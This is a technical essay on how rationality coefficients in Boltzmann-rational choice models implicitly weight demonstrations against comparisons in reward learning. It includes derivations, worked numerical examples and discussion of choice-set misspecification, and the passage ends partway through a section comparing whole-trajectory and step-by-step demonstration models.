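# Rationality coefficients as the hidden weighting between demonstrations and comparisons in reward learning

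## Demonstrations and comparisons as noisy choices

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want a machine to do from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores how good each behaviour is, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. These rules are hard to write. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot arm that must move efficiently and also keep suitable distances from a table and a person. A heavier weight on efficiency may smooth the motion in one room but bring the arm too close to the person in another. In reward learning, people instead supply evidence about what they want, and an algorithm looks for the reward function that best accounts for it.

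Much of that evidence comes in two forms, demonstrations and comparisons, and both concern trajectories. A trajectory is a whole course of behaviour, such as the sequence of states and actions in a robot's movement or a complete written answer from a language model. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show what they want. A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two trajectories they are shown. Learning from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, and learning from comparisons is called preference-based learning.

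There are good reasons to want both demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration shows the style and timing of an entire motion, but the person has to be able to perform the task. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, had 15 people steer a robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. Earlier driving research that they cite suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so even a competent demonstration can point to the wrong reward. Comparisons avoid these problems because the person only has to recognise the better trajectory. However, each answer carries at most one bit of information, and Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, calls it very inefficient to learn a continuous function of many dimensions from binary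 answers.

Both works therefore use a method named DemPref, which forms a rough belief about the reward from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. In the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration and 10 comparisons were as accurate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a simulated arm. More demonstrations did not always help, so how far to trust each source was already an issue. With the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting from three worked worse than starting from one because the belief became more concentrated on the wrong rewards.

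Demonstrations and comparisons also leave different parts of the reward uncertain. In small gridworlds (mazes of squares used as test problems), Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, found that demonstrations gave confident reward estimates along the expert's path but very little information away from it. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, but could give a high reward to squares that trajectories merely pass through often. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many reward functions remain possible after each kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the fewest with five items of each kind, but comparisons left the fewest with unlimited data, because they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones, while a demonstration only ranks one trajectory above the rest.

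### A choice model with one free number

To learn from both sources at once, an algorithm needs a single account of how a person's reward function produces behaviour, mistakes included. The usual account is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person facing a set of options C picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. That sum, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality coefficient. Some authors work with its inverse, 1/β, and call that the temperature.

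Suppose a person chooses among three routes for a robot, worth 2, 1 and 0 units of reward.

| β | Picks the 2 | Picks the 1 | Picks the 0 | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0.007 |

At β = 0, the reward has no effect and the person chooses at random. At moderate values, the best option is the most likely choice, small mistakes are fairly common, and large mistakes are rare. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a choice by exp(β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The coefficient has meaning only relative to the unit of reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

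### Where the exponential comes from

To derive the exponential in the formula, Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. They translate this into the condition that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε.

Many patterns of choice meet that condition. With the three routes and an average shortfall of 0.42, a person could take the best route 79% of the time, the worst 21% of the time, and never the middle one. That would be an odd thing to assume without evidence. The principle of maximum entropy picks, from all the distributions with the right average, the one that is most spread out, on the grounds that it builds in no further assumption. Formally, one maximises the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c) subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to one, and Σ p(c) r(c)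 equals the best reward minus ε. Attach a Lagrange multiplier β to the reward condition and a multiplier μ to the other, and set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

−log p(c) − 1 + β · r(c) − μ = 0.

Solving for p(c) gives a constant times exp(β · r(c)), which is the Boltzmann formula. The rationality coefficient β is the multiplier on the shortfall condition.

Each ε goes with exactly one β. The rate at which expected reward rises with β equals the variance of the reward across the person's choices, and that variance is positive unless all the options are equally good. So a higher β always means a smaller shortfall. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the gap between the best option and the plain average of all of them (1.00 in the table), β is zero. A still larger ε requires a negative β, which describes somebody who leans towards the worse options, and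 the limit is the gap between best and worst. (The paper prints that gap with its sign reversed.)

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems a little strong. The equivalence holds for their averaged version of satisficing, but Simon's satisficer takes any option above a threshold, and the most spread-out distribution for such a person is uniform over the acceptable options rather than exponential in reward. The link between ε and β also depends on the set of options and the reward function. Removing the worst of the three routes lowers the shortfall at β = 1 from 0.42 to 0.27, so two people with the same coefficient may not be equally careless.

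Other lines of argument reach the same formula. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, collects several from economics, psychology and information theory. The best known is due to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959 and rests on the independence of irrelevant alternatives: how strongly someone favours a over b should not depend on what else is on offer. In the version Pitis uses, the ratio of the two probabilities is a function ψ of the difference in reward and of nothing else. With three options, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c has to equal the ratio of a to c, so

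ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero. John Yellott proved a related result in 1977 about a person who adds an independent random error to each reward and chooses the option with the highest total. With three or more options, this person obeys Luce's condition only if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. Gumbel errors again give the Boltzmann formula.

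The argument depends on that third option. With only two options, as in a comparison, any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies the axiom, so Pitis describes the exponential form as natural for pairwise choices but not forced by the axiom. A demonstration is a choice among a great many alternatives, so the axiom does force the exponential form, but it is also easier to doubt in that case. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases because there are ten of them. A robot's possible routes include far more near-duplicates.

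Pitis also proposes the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent ought to choose. Whether people obey them is a separate, empirical question. The derivations determine the form of the choice probabilities, but none of them fixes β, which describes how noisy a given person's choices are at a given task.

### Choice sets and groundings

A comparison is plainly a choice, but a demonstration looks less like one, and pressing an off switch even less. Jeon and colleagues contributed a model, called reward-rational choice, that treats all of these as Boltzmann-rational choices. It requires a choice set C, which contains the options the person could have taken, whether or not anyone displayed them. It also requires a grounding function ψ (unrelated to the ψ of Luce's argument), which maps each option to a trajectory, because the reward function scores trajectories and cannot score a button press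 or a sentence.

A person watching a robot can press its off switch or do nothing, so the choice set has two options. Doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch grounds to the trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still until time runs out. A press then counts as evidence that the halted trajectory has the higher reward. Some options ground to many trajectories. For example, the instruction "avoid the rug" grounds to a uniform distribution over all trajectories that stay off the rug, and the model uses their average reward.

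For comparisons and demonstrations the grounding is trivial, as each option already is a trajectory, and all the difference lies in the choice set. In a comparison it contains the two trajectories on display, ξ₁ and ξ₂. Writing β_C for the coefficient of comparisons, the probability of choosing ξ₁ is

P(ξ₁ | r) = exp(β_C · r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β_C · r(ξ₁)) + exp(β_C · r(ξ₂))].

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the standard way to learn from comparisons of language-model answers. In a demonstration the choice set is Ξ, every trajectory the person could have produced. With β_D for demonstrations, the probability of the demonstration ξ_D is

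P(ξ_D | r) = exp(β_D · r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β_D · r(ξ)), with the sum over all ξ in Ξ.

For fixed observed choices, these expressions are likelihood functions of r. Bayesian methods multiply the likelihood by a prior belief about the reward function to get an updated belief. Other methods search for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

The demonstration formula depends on the set of trajectories the demonstrator implicitly chose from, which nobody observes. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a wrong guess about this set can make the inferred reward worse. The formula also sums over the whole set, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that it is not generally usable as it stands because the set is large and possibly infinite. Researchers have approximated the sum, for instance by fitting a simple curve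 to the reward around the demonstration or by sampling trajectories.

Other papers model a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that a person cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes are partly random. In their model, the probability of each action grows exponentially with β times its long-run value, and the normaliser runs over the actions available at that step. Baur and colleagues and Larian and colleagues also work step by step. In these models, β_D multiplies the long-run value of one action instead of the total reward of a whole trajectory, so a β_D that suits one version may not suit the other.

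### One likelihood for both sources

Once every item of feedback has a likelihood in terms of the same reward function, combining them is a matter of multiplication. For n items, where item i has its own choice set C_i, grounding ψ_i and coefficient β_i, Jeon and colleagues write the probability of the whole collection as

P(c₁, …, c_n | r) = Π exp(β_i · r(ψ_i(c_i))) / Σ exp(β_i · r(ψ_i(c))),

with the product over the items and each sum over the options c in C_i. For demonstrations and comparisons it comes to one demonstration factor, with β_D, for each demonstration, times one comparison factor, with β_C, for each comparison. The formula has no separate place for a weight on either source. Apart from the choice sets and the number of items, the coefficients are all that sets how sharply each factor responds to the reward.

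Multiplying the factors is valid only if the items are conditionally independent given the reward. This means that seeing one of the person's choices would not help someone who already knew the reward function predict another. The person's demonstrations and answers may agree with each other, but only because of the shared reward. Bıyık and colleagues explain that a person giving a second demonstration must therefore not take the first into account. A person who thinks "I have shown the left-hand route, so now I'll show the other one" violates this condition. So does a person who misread the instructions and carries the same misunderstanding through every item, because multiplying the factors then counts that one misunderstanding as several independent pieces of evidence.

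Jeon and colleagues identify another case where the independence assumption fails. When people can choose which kind of feedback to give, their choice is informative. Someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct its path, and a product of separate factors omits that information. The assumption is easier to defend when the designer decides what to ask for, such as ten demonstrations followed by a hundred comparisons.

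The formula allows a different coefficient for every item, but the paper's experiments on combining feedback never used this. They took the limit as β goes to infinity, where each likelihood becomes a hard constraint. A demonstration then rules out every reward function under which some other trajectory scores higher, and a comparison rules out every one under which the rejected trajectory scores higher than the chosen one. In a case study with a robot arm, the researchers began with 1,371 candidate reward functions and narrowed them down with a hand-written trial reward, then an improved trajectory, then one comparison. All the remaining candidates produced the right motion in both the two training environments and the two test environments.

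A second experiment tested demonstrations against comparisons in eight 25-by-25 gridworlds, four used for learning and four held out for evaluation. Results were averaged across 50 true reward functions. Over ten rounds of questions, demonstrations narrowed the set of candidate reward functions quickly and then stalled, while comparisons narrowed it further but more slowly. Using both gave lower regret (the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function) than demonstrations alone, and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

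These are fair illustrations of why one would want both sources, but they don't show how to balance them, because β appears in neither constraint. When both coefficients go to infinity, it makes no difference whether one was twice the other or fifty times as large. Hard constraints also suit simulated teachers who never err, since one mistaken answer from a real person would permanently rule out the true reward function. Six years later, Larian and colleagues also let β go to infinity for their analysis, after writing the likelihoods of all their feedback types with one shared β.

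### Default values

Researchers who keep β finite have to choose a value for it, and most have given that choice little thought. Ghosal and colleagues describe two habits. One is to leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. They find this in work by Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), by Christiano and colleagues (2017), and by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained game-playing agents on demonstrations and comparisons together. The other is to fix one value, often by rule of thumb, for every kind of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard approach similarly, with β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Ghosal and colleagues doubt that a single value can be right, because answering a comparison may be much easier than giving a demonstration. If so, people's comparisons should follow their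 reward more closely, and β_C should be higher than the β for demonstrations.

They list DemPref among the works with one value for everything, but by default it uses two. In a footnote to their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set the coefficient for demonstrations to 0.02 unless they note otherwise. Their standard formula for comparisons has no coefficient, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. One extra unit of reward therefore multiplies the odds of a demonstration by about 1.02 and the odds of a comparison answer by about 2.7. This fifty-to-one ratio may be sensible for people who struggle with a keyboard, but readers can find it only by comparing the footnote with the formula.

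Newer methods still involve choosing rationality coefficients. Baur and colleagues learn one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. They present not having to set loss weights as an advantage. Earlier methods set these weights by hand to multiply each source's term in the training objective. In the main experiments, β is 5 for comparisons. For demonstrations, it is 10 in the gridworlds and 5 in the other tasks. Because the feedback is simulated, the learning algorithm can use the same values that generated it, which would be impossible with real people. They mention that such parameters could instead be inferred from data. They attribute each source's relative influence to "the data and feedback models", and the feedback models include β_D and β_C.

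## How the coefficients set each source's pull

The effect of β_D and β_C is easiest to see with a linear reward, which Jeon et al. and Bıyık et al. use in their experiments. The designer describes each trajectory ξ by a list of numbers Φ(ξ), its features. For a robot arm, the features might be the gripper's average distance from the goal and its average height above the table. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), and learning the reward means finding the weights w.

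The logarithm of the joint likelihood turns the product over items into a sum:

L(w) = Σᵢ [β_D w · Φ(ξᵢ) − log Σ_ξ exp(β_D w · Φ(ξ))] + Σⱼ log σ(β_C w · Δⱼ).

Here i indexes the demonstrations and j indexes the comparisons. Δⱼ is the features of the chosen trajectory minus those of the rejected one. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), is the Bradley–Terry formula written in terms of the reward gap.

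### The gradient

The gradient of L is the direction in which a small change to w raises the likelihood fastest. Each item's contribution to the gradient is its pull on the weights. At the best fit, these pulls cancel, so the gradient is zero.

For a demonstration, the derivative of β_D w · Φ(ξᵢ) is β_D Φ(ξᵢ). The derivative of the log-normaliser is β_D times an average of Φ over all trajectories, in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability under the model. Writing E[Φ] for that average, the demonstration contributes

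β_D × (Φ(ξᵢ) − E[Φ]).

For a comparison, the derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). If pⱼ is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose, the comparison contributes

β_C × (1 − pⱼ) × Δⱼ.

Both expressions measure how far the data differ from the model's predictions. If a demonstration keeps the gripper lower than the model predicts, it pulls the weights towards favouring low positions. A comparison has almost no pull if the model gave its outcome a 99% probability, but a strong pull if the model gave it only 20%.

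Each coefficient multiplies its source's whole contribution and also affects the prediction inside the brackets, because E[Φ] and pⱼ depend on β. When w is zero, the model predicts random choices at any β, so each pull is exactly proportional to its coefficient. As the weights grow, the coefficient's effect on the prediction matters more. With a higher β_D, the model predicts demonstrations closer to the best trajectory. The same demonstrations may then fall short of the prediction, which reverses their pull.

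The demonstration formula that Bıyık and colleagues give leaves out the normaliser, so its gradient is β_D Φ(ξᵢ), with no expected features to subtract. The pull therefore never weakens as the fit improves, and only a limit on the length of w stops w from growing. In this version β_D is just a multiplier, so doubling it has the same effect as entering every demonstration twice. The pull also depends on where the designer puts the zero of each feature, which makes no difference in the full formula.

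### Curvature and information

The gradient gives the direction of the pull, but not how firmly a source holds the weights once they are near its preferred value. That depends on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. Differentiating L again and reversing the sign gives

β_D² n_D Cov(Φ) + β_C² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ΔⱼΔⱼᵀ,

where n_D is the number of demonstrations and Cov(Φ) is the covariance of the features under the model's own predictions at β_D. Statisticians call this matrix the Fisher information. With plenty of data, its inverse approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the comparison part for language-model reward training, with β_C left at 1.

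The square arises because β multiplies the gradient and also sets how quickly the predicted probabilities respond to a change in w. This means a low β requires many more comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a single comparison carries information β²q(1 − q) about the reward gap between its two options, where q is the probability of choosing one of them. This is at most β²/4. Xing also gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better when the size of the gap is known. For an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is about 81 comparisons if β times the gap is 0.2, and about 324 if it is 0.1.

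Raising β makes a source more informative only up to a point, because the variance q(1 − q) also depends on β and eventually shrinks faster than β² grows. The table gives the information that one comparison carries about the overall scale of the reward, (β × gap)² × q(1 − q).

| β × reward gap | Chance of picking the better option | q(1 − q) | Information about scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
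| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The peak is at about 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. With β fixed, the table shows the effect of widening the gap. When two trajectories have nearly the same features, the answer is uncertain but provides little information about the weights. The answer also provides little information when the trajectories are very different, because it is almost certain in advance. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is. The table also shows the effect of raising β with the gap fixed. If a model assumes that people are very careful, their correct choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

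Demonstrations follow the same pattern. In the earlier example of three routes worth 2, 1 and 0, the information one demonstration carries about scale rises from 0.42 at β = 1 to 0.63 at β = 2, then falls to 0.17 at β = 5.

This fall in information applies only to learning how large a gap is. When the size of the gap is known and the comparison is used to learn which option is better, the information keeps growing with β. Xing gives this information as βδ · tanh(βδ/2), where δ is the size of the gap.

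Ghosal and colleagues state as a proposition that a learner becomes more confident about the reward as β rises. Their proof covers the two ends of the range. At β = 0, the learner's belief about the reward stays at the prior. As β goes to infinity, the learner rules out every reward function that ranks another option above the chosen one. In between, confidence need not rise steadily. Suppose the learner sees one comparison and considers only two possible reward gaps, 1 and 3, both in favour of the chosen option. From an even prior, the belief moves to 43% for the gap of 1 and 57% for the gap of 3 at β = 1, but it returns to 50–50 as β goes to infinity, because a perfectly rational person would make the same choice in either case.

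### Two options, two sources

A small example shows how the multiplier and the prediction can work against each other. Suppose there are only two possible trajectories, A and B, and the unknown is the reward gap d = r(A) − r(B). Nine of 10 demonstrations show A, and 60 of 100 comparisons favour A. Here a demonstration is also a choice between A and B, so the two sources differ only in their counts, their results and their coefficients. Let β_C = 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives

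10β_D × [0.9 − σ(β_D d)] + 100 × [0.6 − σ(d)] = 0.

The comparisons alone fit best at σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln 1.5 = 0.41. The demonstrations alone fit best at σ(β_D d) = 0.9, so d = ln 9 / β_D = 2.20 / β_D. The joint fit always lies between these two values.

With β_D held at 1, a loss weight λ on the demonstrations' log-likelihood changes the equation to

10λ × [0.9 − σ(d)] + 100 × [0.6 − σ(d)] = 0.

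The next table varies β_D and λ separately over the same series of values. The β_D columns use λ = 1, and the last column uses β_D = 1.

| Value | Demonstrations' own best fit, varying β_D | Joint fit, varying β_D | Joint fit, varying λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 5.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.10 |

At first, raising β_D has the effect expected of a weight. The demonstrations support A more strongly than the comparisons do, and the joint fit rises towards the value they support. It peaks at 0.54, near β_D = 1.7, and then falls. At β_D = 5.42, the demonstrations' own best fit equals the comparisons', so the joint fit is the same as it would be without the demonstrations. Above that value, the demonstrations pull the fitted gap below the one the comparisons support.

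The demonstrations gain influence as β_D rises. At the joint fit, they supply 3% of the total curvature when β_D is 0.5, 25% when it is 2 and 71% when it is 10. But the reward gap they imply between A and B shrinks. Someone who picks B one time in ten must see little difference between A and B if they are very careful, but probably sees a large difference if they are careless, since their preference shows despite the carelessness.

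The loss weight has a steadier effect because it works like repeating the data. Setting λ = 10 is equivalent to having 100 demonstrations, 90 of which show A. Adding the comparisons gives 150 choices of A out of 200, so the fitted gap is ln(150/50) = 1.10. The fitted gap is 1.93 at λ = 100 and approaches ln 9 = 2.20 as λ grows. λ never changes the gap that the demonstrations alone support, because it multiplies the bracket without changing the prediction inside it.

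If weights w₁ fit one source best at β = 1, then w₁/β fit it best at any other β, because the model's predictions for that source depend only on the product βw. A coefficient therefore rescales the reward that best fits its source. When β times the reward gap is small, this rescaling has little effect on the source's pull, and β behaves much like a loss weight. For example, the two joint fits in the first row of the table differ by only about 0.01.

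### Coefficients used as weights, and weights nobody chose

Changing β and reweighting observations have similar effects when the reward gap is small, which may explain why people treat them as interchangeable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* trains language-model rewards by giving each comparison its own β between 0 and 1, with a lower value when another language model judges that the person's choice probably reflects a cognitive bias. The paper calls this "reweighting observations", but the adjusted β replaces the usual constant inside the Bradley–Terry formula.

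When the reward model scores two answers equally, β acts like a loss weight, and a comparison with β = 0.1 pulls a tenth as hard as one with β = 1. But the pull of the β = 1 comparison fades much faster as the model comes to agree with it. The two pulls are equal at a reward gap of about 3.1, and at a gap of 5 the β = 0.1 comparison pulls nearly six times as hard. A loss weight of 0.1 would have kept its pull at a tenth throughout. The method worked well in the paper's tests, but the baselines were fixed and random values of β, so the results don't show whether a true loss weight would have done better or worse.

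Averaging can also introduce loss weights unnoticed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) writes the log-likelihoods of comparisons and demonstrations as averages over their datasets. Using an average instead of a sum doesn't change the fit to a single source, but adding the two averages gives each source the same total weight, regardless of how many items it has. In the two-option example, 10 demonstrations would count as much as 100 comparisons. This is the λ = 10 case, where the fitted gap would be 1.10 instead of 0.52.

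The objective printed by Baur and colleagues adds up the average log-likelihood of each feedback type, but the Bayesian formula they start from multiplies the likelihoods of all the items, which calls for summing the log-likelihoods instead of averaging them. Taken literally, the printed objective weights each type's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its dataset. This seems to conflict with their argument that the method needs no weights between feedback types.

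The probability model implies λ = 1 for every source. Choosing any other value means trusting that source more or less than the model warrants. A rationality coefficient is a claim about how people choose, so it can be true or false. Accordingly, *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* recommends equal coefficients for feedback of the same type from the same source, such as two preferences from one person.

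### Ratio and absolute size

If nothing limits the size of the weights, the direction of the fitted w, meaning the relative importance of the features, depends on the coefficients only through the ratio β_D/β_C. This is because w appears in the joint likelihood only in the products β_D w and β_C w. If a designer doubles both coefficients, the best-fitting w is halved and every predicted probability stays the same. In the two-option example, moving from β_D = β_C = 1 to β_D = β_C = 2 changes the fitted gap from 0.52 to 0.26.

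Seeing a change of direction takes at least two features. Imagine a delivery robot whose reward depends on quietness and speed. Each of 10 demonstrations is a choice between two routes that differ by one unit of quietness, and nine take the quieter route. Each of 100 comparisons is between two routes that differ by one unit of speed, and 60 favour the faster one. The fitted weight on quietness is 2.20/β_D and the fitted weight on speed is 0.41/β_C, so

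quietness weight / speed weight = 5.42 × β_C/β_D.

Halving β_D doubles the relative importance of quietness. A designer who lowers β_D to reduce the influence of unreliable-looking demonstrations therefore gets a robot that gives more weight to quietness, the one feature learned only from the demonstrations. The estimate is also less certain, since the curvature falls with the square of β_D, but a method that keeps only the best-fitting weights discards that information. A loss weight on the demonstrations would have no effect here, because the sources don't conflict.

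A prior on the weights makes the sizes of the coefficients matter. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Shen and colleagues note that such a prior adds the identity matrix, divided by the prior's variance, to the Fisher information. That term does not contain β, so the sizes of the coefficients determine how strong the data are relative to the prior. Fixing the length of w also makes the sizes matter, since the weights can no longer shrink to offset a higher β. The table shows the ratio of the quietness weight to the speed weight in the delivery example when the two coefficients are equal.

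| β_D = β_C | No limit on w | Gaussian prior, variance 1 | Length of w fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5.42 | 3.19 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 5.42 | 5.36 | 24.5 |

The ratio of the coefficients is 1 in every row, yet with a prior or a fixed length the robot's priorities reverse between the top row and the others. When both coefficients are 0.1, fitting the choices would take very large weights, which the prior rules out. Each weight then ends up roughly in proportion to its source's pull at zero, which is β times the number of items times the excess over an even split. This is 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.4 for quietness and 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1 for speed, so speed gets the larger weight because it has more data. When both coefficients are 10, small weights are enough to fit the choices, and the prior hardly affects them. The fixed length, however, makes the weights too large.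 Weights of about 0.22 and 0.04 would fit the data best, but the total length must be 1. The extra length goes almost entirely to quietness, because too large a weight there worsens the fit to only ten choices.

Methods fix the scale of the reward in several ways. Jeon and colleagues place their gridworld reward functions on a sphere of radius 1, because rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is best. This is harmless in their experiments, where the simulated teachers never err and a constraint such as w · Δ ≥ 0 holds at any positive scale. With a finite β, fixing the radius would make the absolute size of β a substantive assumption. Baur and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and multiply its term by an adjustable number. They report stable performance over a broad range of values, but changing the number can shift the balance between sources even when β_D and β_C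 stay fixed. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* adds a penalty on steep changes in reward along a trajectory, which also favours smaller rewards.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that fixing the reward of one reference option makes the best-fitting reward for comparisons unique. This holds only if the coefficient already has a fixed value, because fixing one reward removes the freedom to add a constant to every reward but does not set the scale.

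Whether a change in β can exactly offset a change in the reward's scale also depends on how the model treats demonstrations. Doubling β and halving the reward leaves the predictions unchanged for whole-trajectory choices and for the step-by-step model of Baur and colleagues, in which the long-run value of an action scales with the reward. In the formula that Ghosal and colleagues print, the long-run value includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour that does not shrink with the reward. The predictions therefore change, and the absolute size of β_D matters even without a prior.

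In DemPref, a β_D of 0.02 keeps the demonstrations weak because the length of w is limited. Bıyık and colleagues let w have any length up to 1 and treat every allowed value as equally likely beforehand. Without this limit, under the full demonstration formula, demonstrations alone would lead to the same direction at 0.02 as at 1, but the weights at 0.02 would be fifty times as long.

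## Why equal coefficients do not give equal weight

Setting β_D equal to β_C can favor one source, even if the designer has no view about which is noisier and means to be neutral. A coefficient only multiplies the reward inside a choice model. The designer also decides which options the model contains, how many choices make up a demonstration, how to score a trajectory, and whether to sum or average the data. Each of these decisions can change a source's influence as much as a large change in β would.

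### How many options the person had

Suppose β is 2 and one option is worth one unit more than the others, which are all equally good. With N options, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the best one with probability e² / (e² + N − 1). The last column of the table gives the β that would keep this probability at 88%.

| Options | Chance of picking the best at β = 2 | β needed for 88% |
|---|---|---|
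| 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 45% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 8.9 |

A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration may be a choice among thousands or more. With both coefficients at 2, the model describes a person who compares pairs carefully but demonstrates almost at random. For a person who picks the best option 88% of the time in both tasks, β_C is 2, but β_D is 8.9 if the designer assumes a thousand possible demonstrations and 15.8 if the designer assumes a million.

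The choice set also affects how much the learner infers from a choice. Suppose a person picks the best option, and the learner is unsure whether the reward gap between it and each of the others is 1 or 3. With two options and β = 2, the choice favours a gap of 3 by only 1.13 to 1, because the person would probably have made it either way. With a thousand options and the same β, it favours a gap of 3 by 39 to 1, because the person would rarely have picked the best option if the gap were 1. In the earlier example where nine of 10 demonstrations showed A, the demonstrations alone implied a reward gap of 2.20 at β_D = 1. If the designer assumes that the demonstrators could also have chosen 998 other trajectories as bad as B, the same data imply a gap of 9.10.

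The strength of the evidence from a choice depends on how rare the good options are, not simply on how many options there are. If a designer replaces every option with ten near-identical copies, each probability falls tenfold under every reward function, so the shape of the likelihood doesn't change. Using a finer grid of possible speeds therefore has little effect, but adding a thousand pointless detours to the choice set makes a direct route look like much stronger evidence.

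For demonstrations, the designer has to guess which trajectories the person could have chosen from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested what happens when the guess is wrong. They used 20-by-20 gridworlds with patches of lava, where a robot can make up to 35 moves in eight directions. Because that allows about 4 × 10³¹ move sequences, they kept only the trajectories that were best under at least one candidate reward function. From these they drew one set for the simulated person and a different set that the robot assumed the person was choosing from. The person gave the best demonstration in their own set.

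The mistake was usually harmless. For every kind of error tested, the median loss of true reward was zero compared with a robot that knew the right set. When both sets contained the best demonstration, assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident, and assuming too many tended to make it underconfident. This cannot be a general rule, because if the assumed set contains only the demonstration itself, the demonstration has probability 1 under every reward function. The robot then learns nothing, which is as underconfident as it can be. Whether the robot becomes overconfident or underconfident must therefore depend on which options the designer adds or leaves out.

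Freedman and colleagues also prove that these errors cancel on average if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and if each mistake is as likely as its reverse. The second condition seems doubtful, since designers probably overlook people's limits more often than they assume limits that don't exist.

The severe failures came when the two sets overlapped only partly and the best option was in the robot's set alone. The loss could then be about ten times the largest loss in the neighbouring cases. In one example, a person assumes that a demonstration has to end at the square marked "goal", and the only way there is long and crosses lava. The robot's set also includes a trajectory that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The robot assumes the person rejected that trajectory, and so learns a badly wrong reward. Lowering β_D would weaken the wrong inference but not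 correct it.

### One choice or a string of choices

A designer who settles on a choice set still has to decide whether a demonstration is one choice from it or a series of smaller choices. The step-by-step model, in the form that Baur and colleagues use, gives a demonstration the probability

P(ξ_D | r) = Π exp(β_D · Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β_D · Q*(s, b)),

where the product runs over the states s and actions a in the demonstration, and each sum runs over the actions b available in that state. Q*(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

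The two models sometimes agree. Suppose a demonstration consists of ten unrelated decisions, each worth 1 if the person gets it right and 0 otherwise, with no discount for later rewards. Both models then give a perfect demonstration the probability σ(β)¹⁰.

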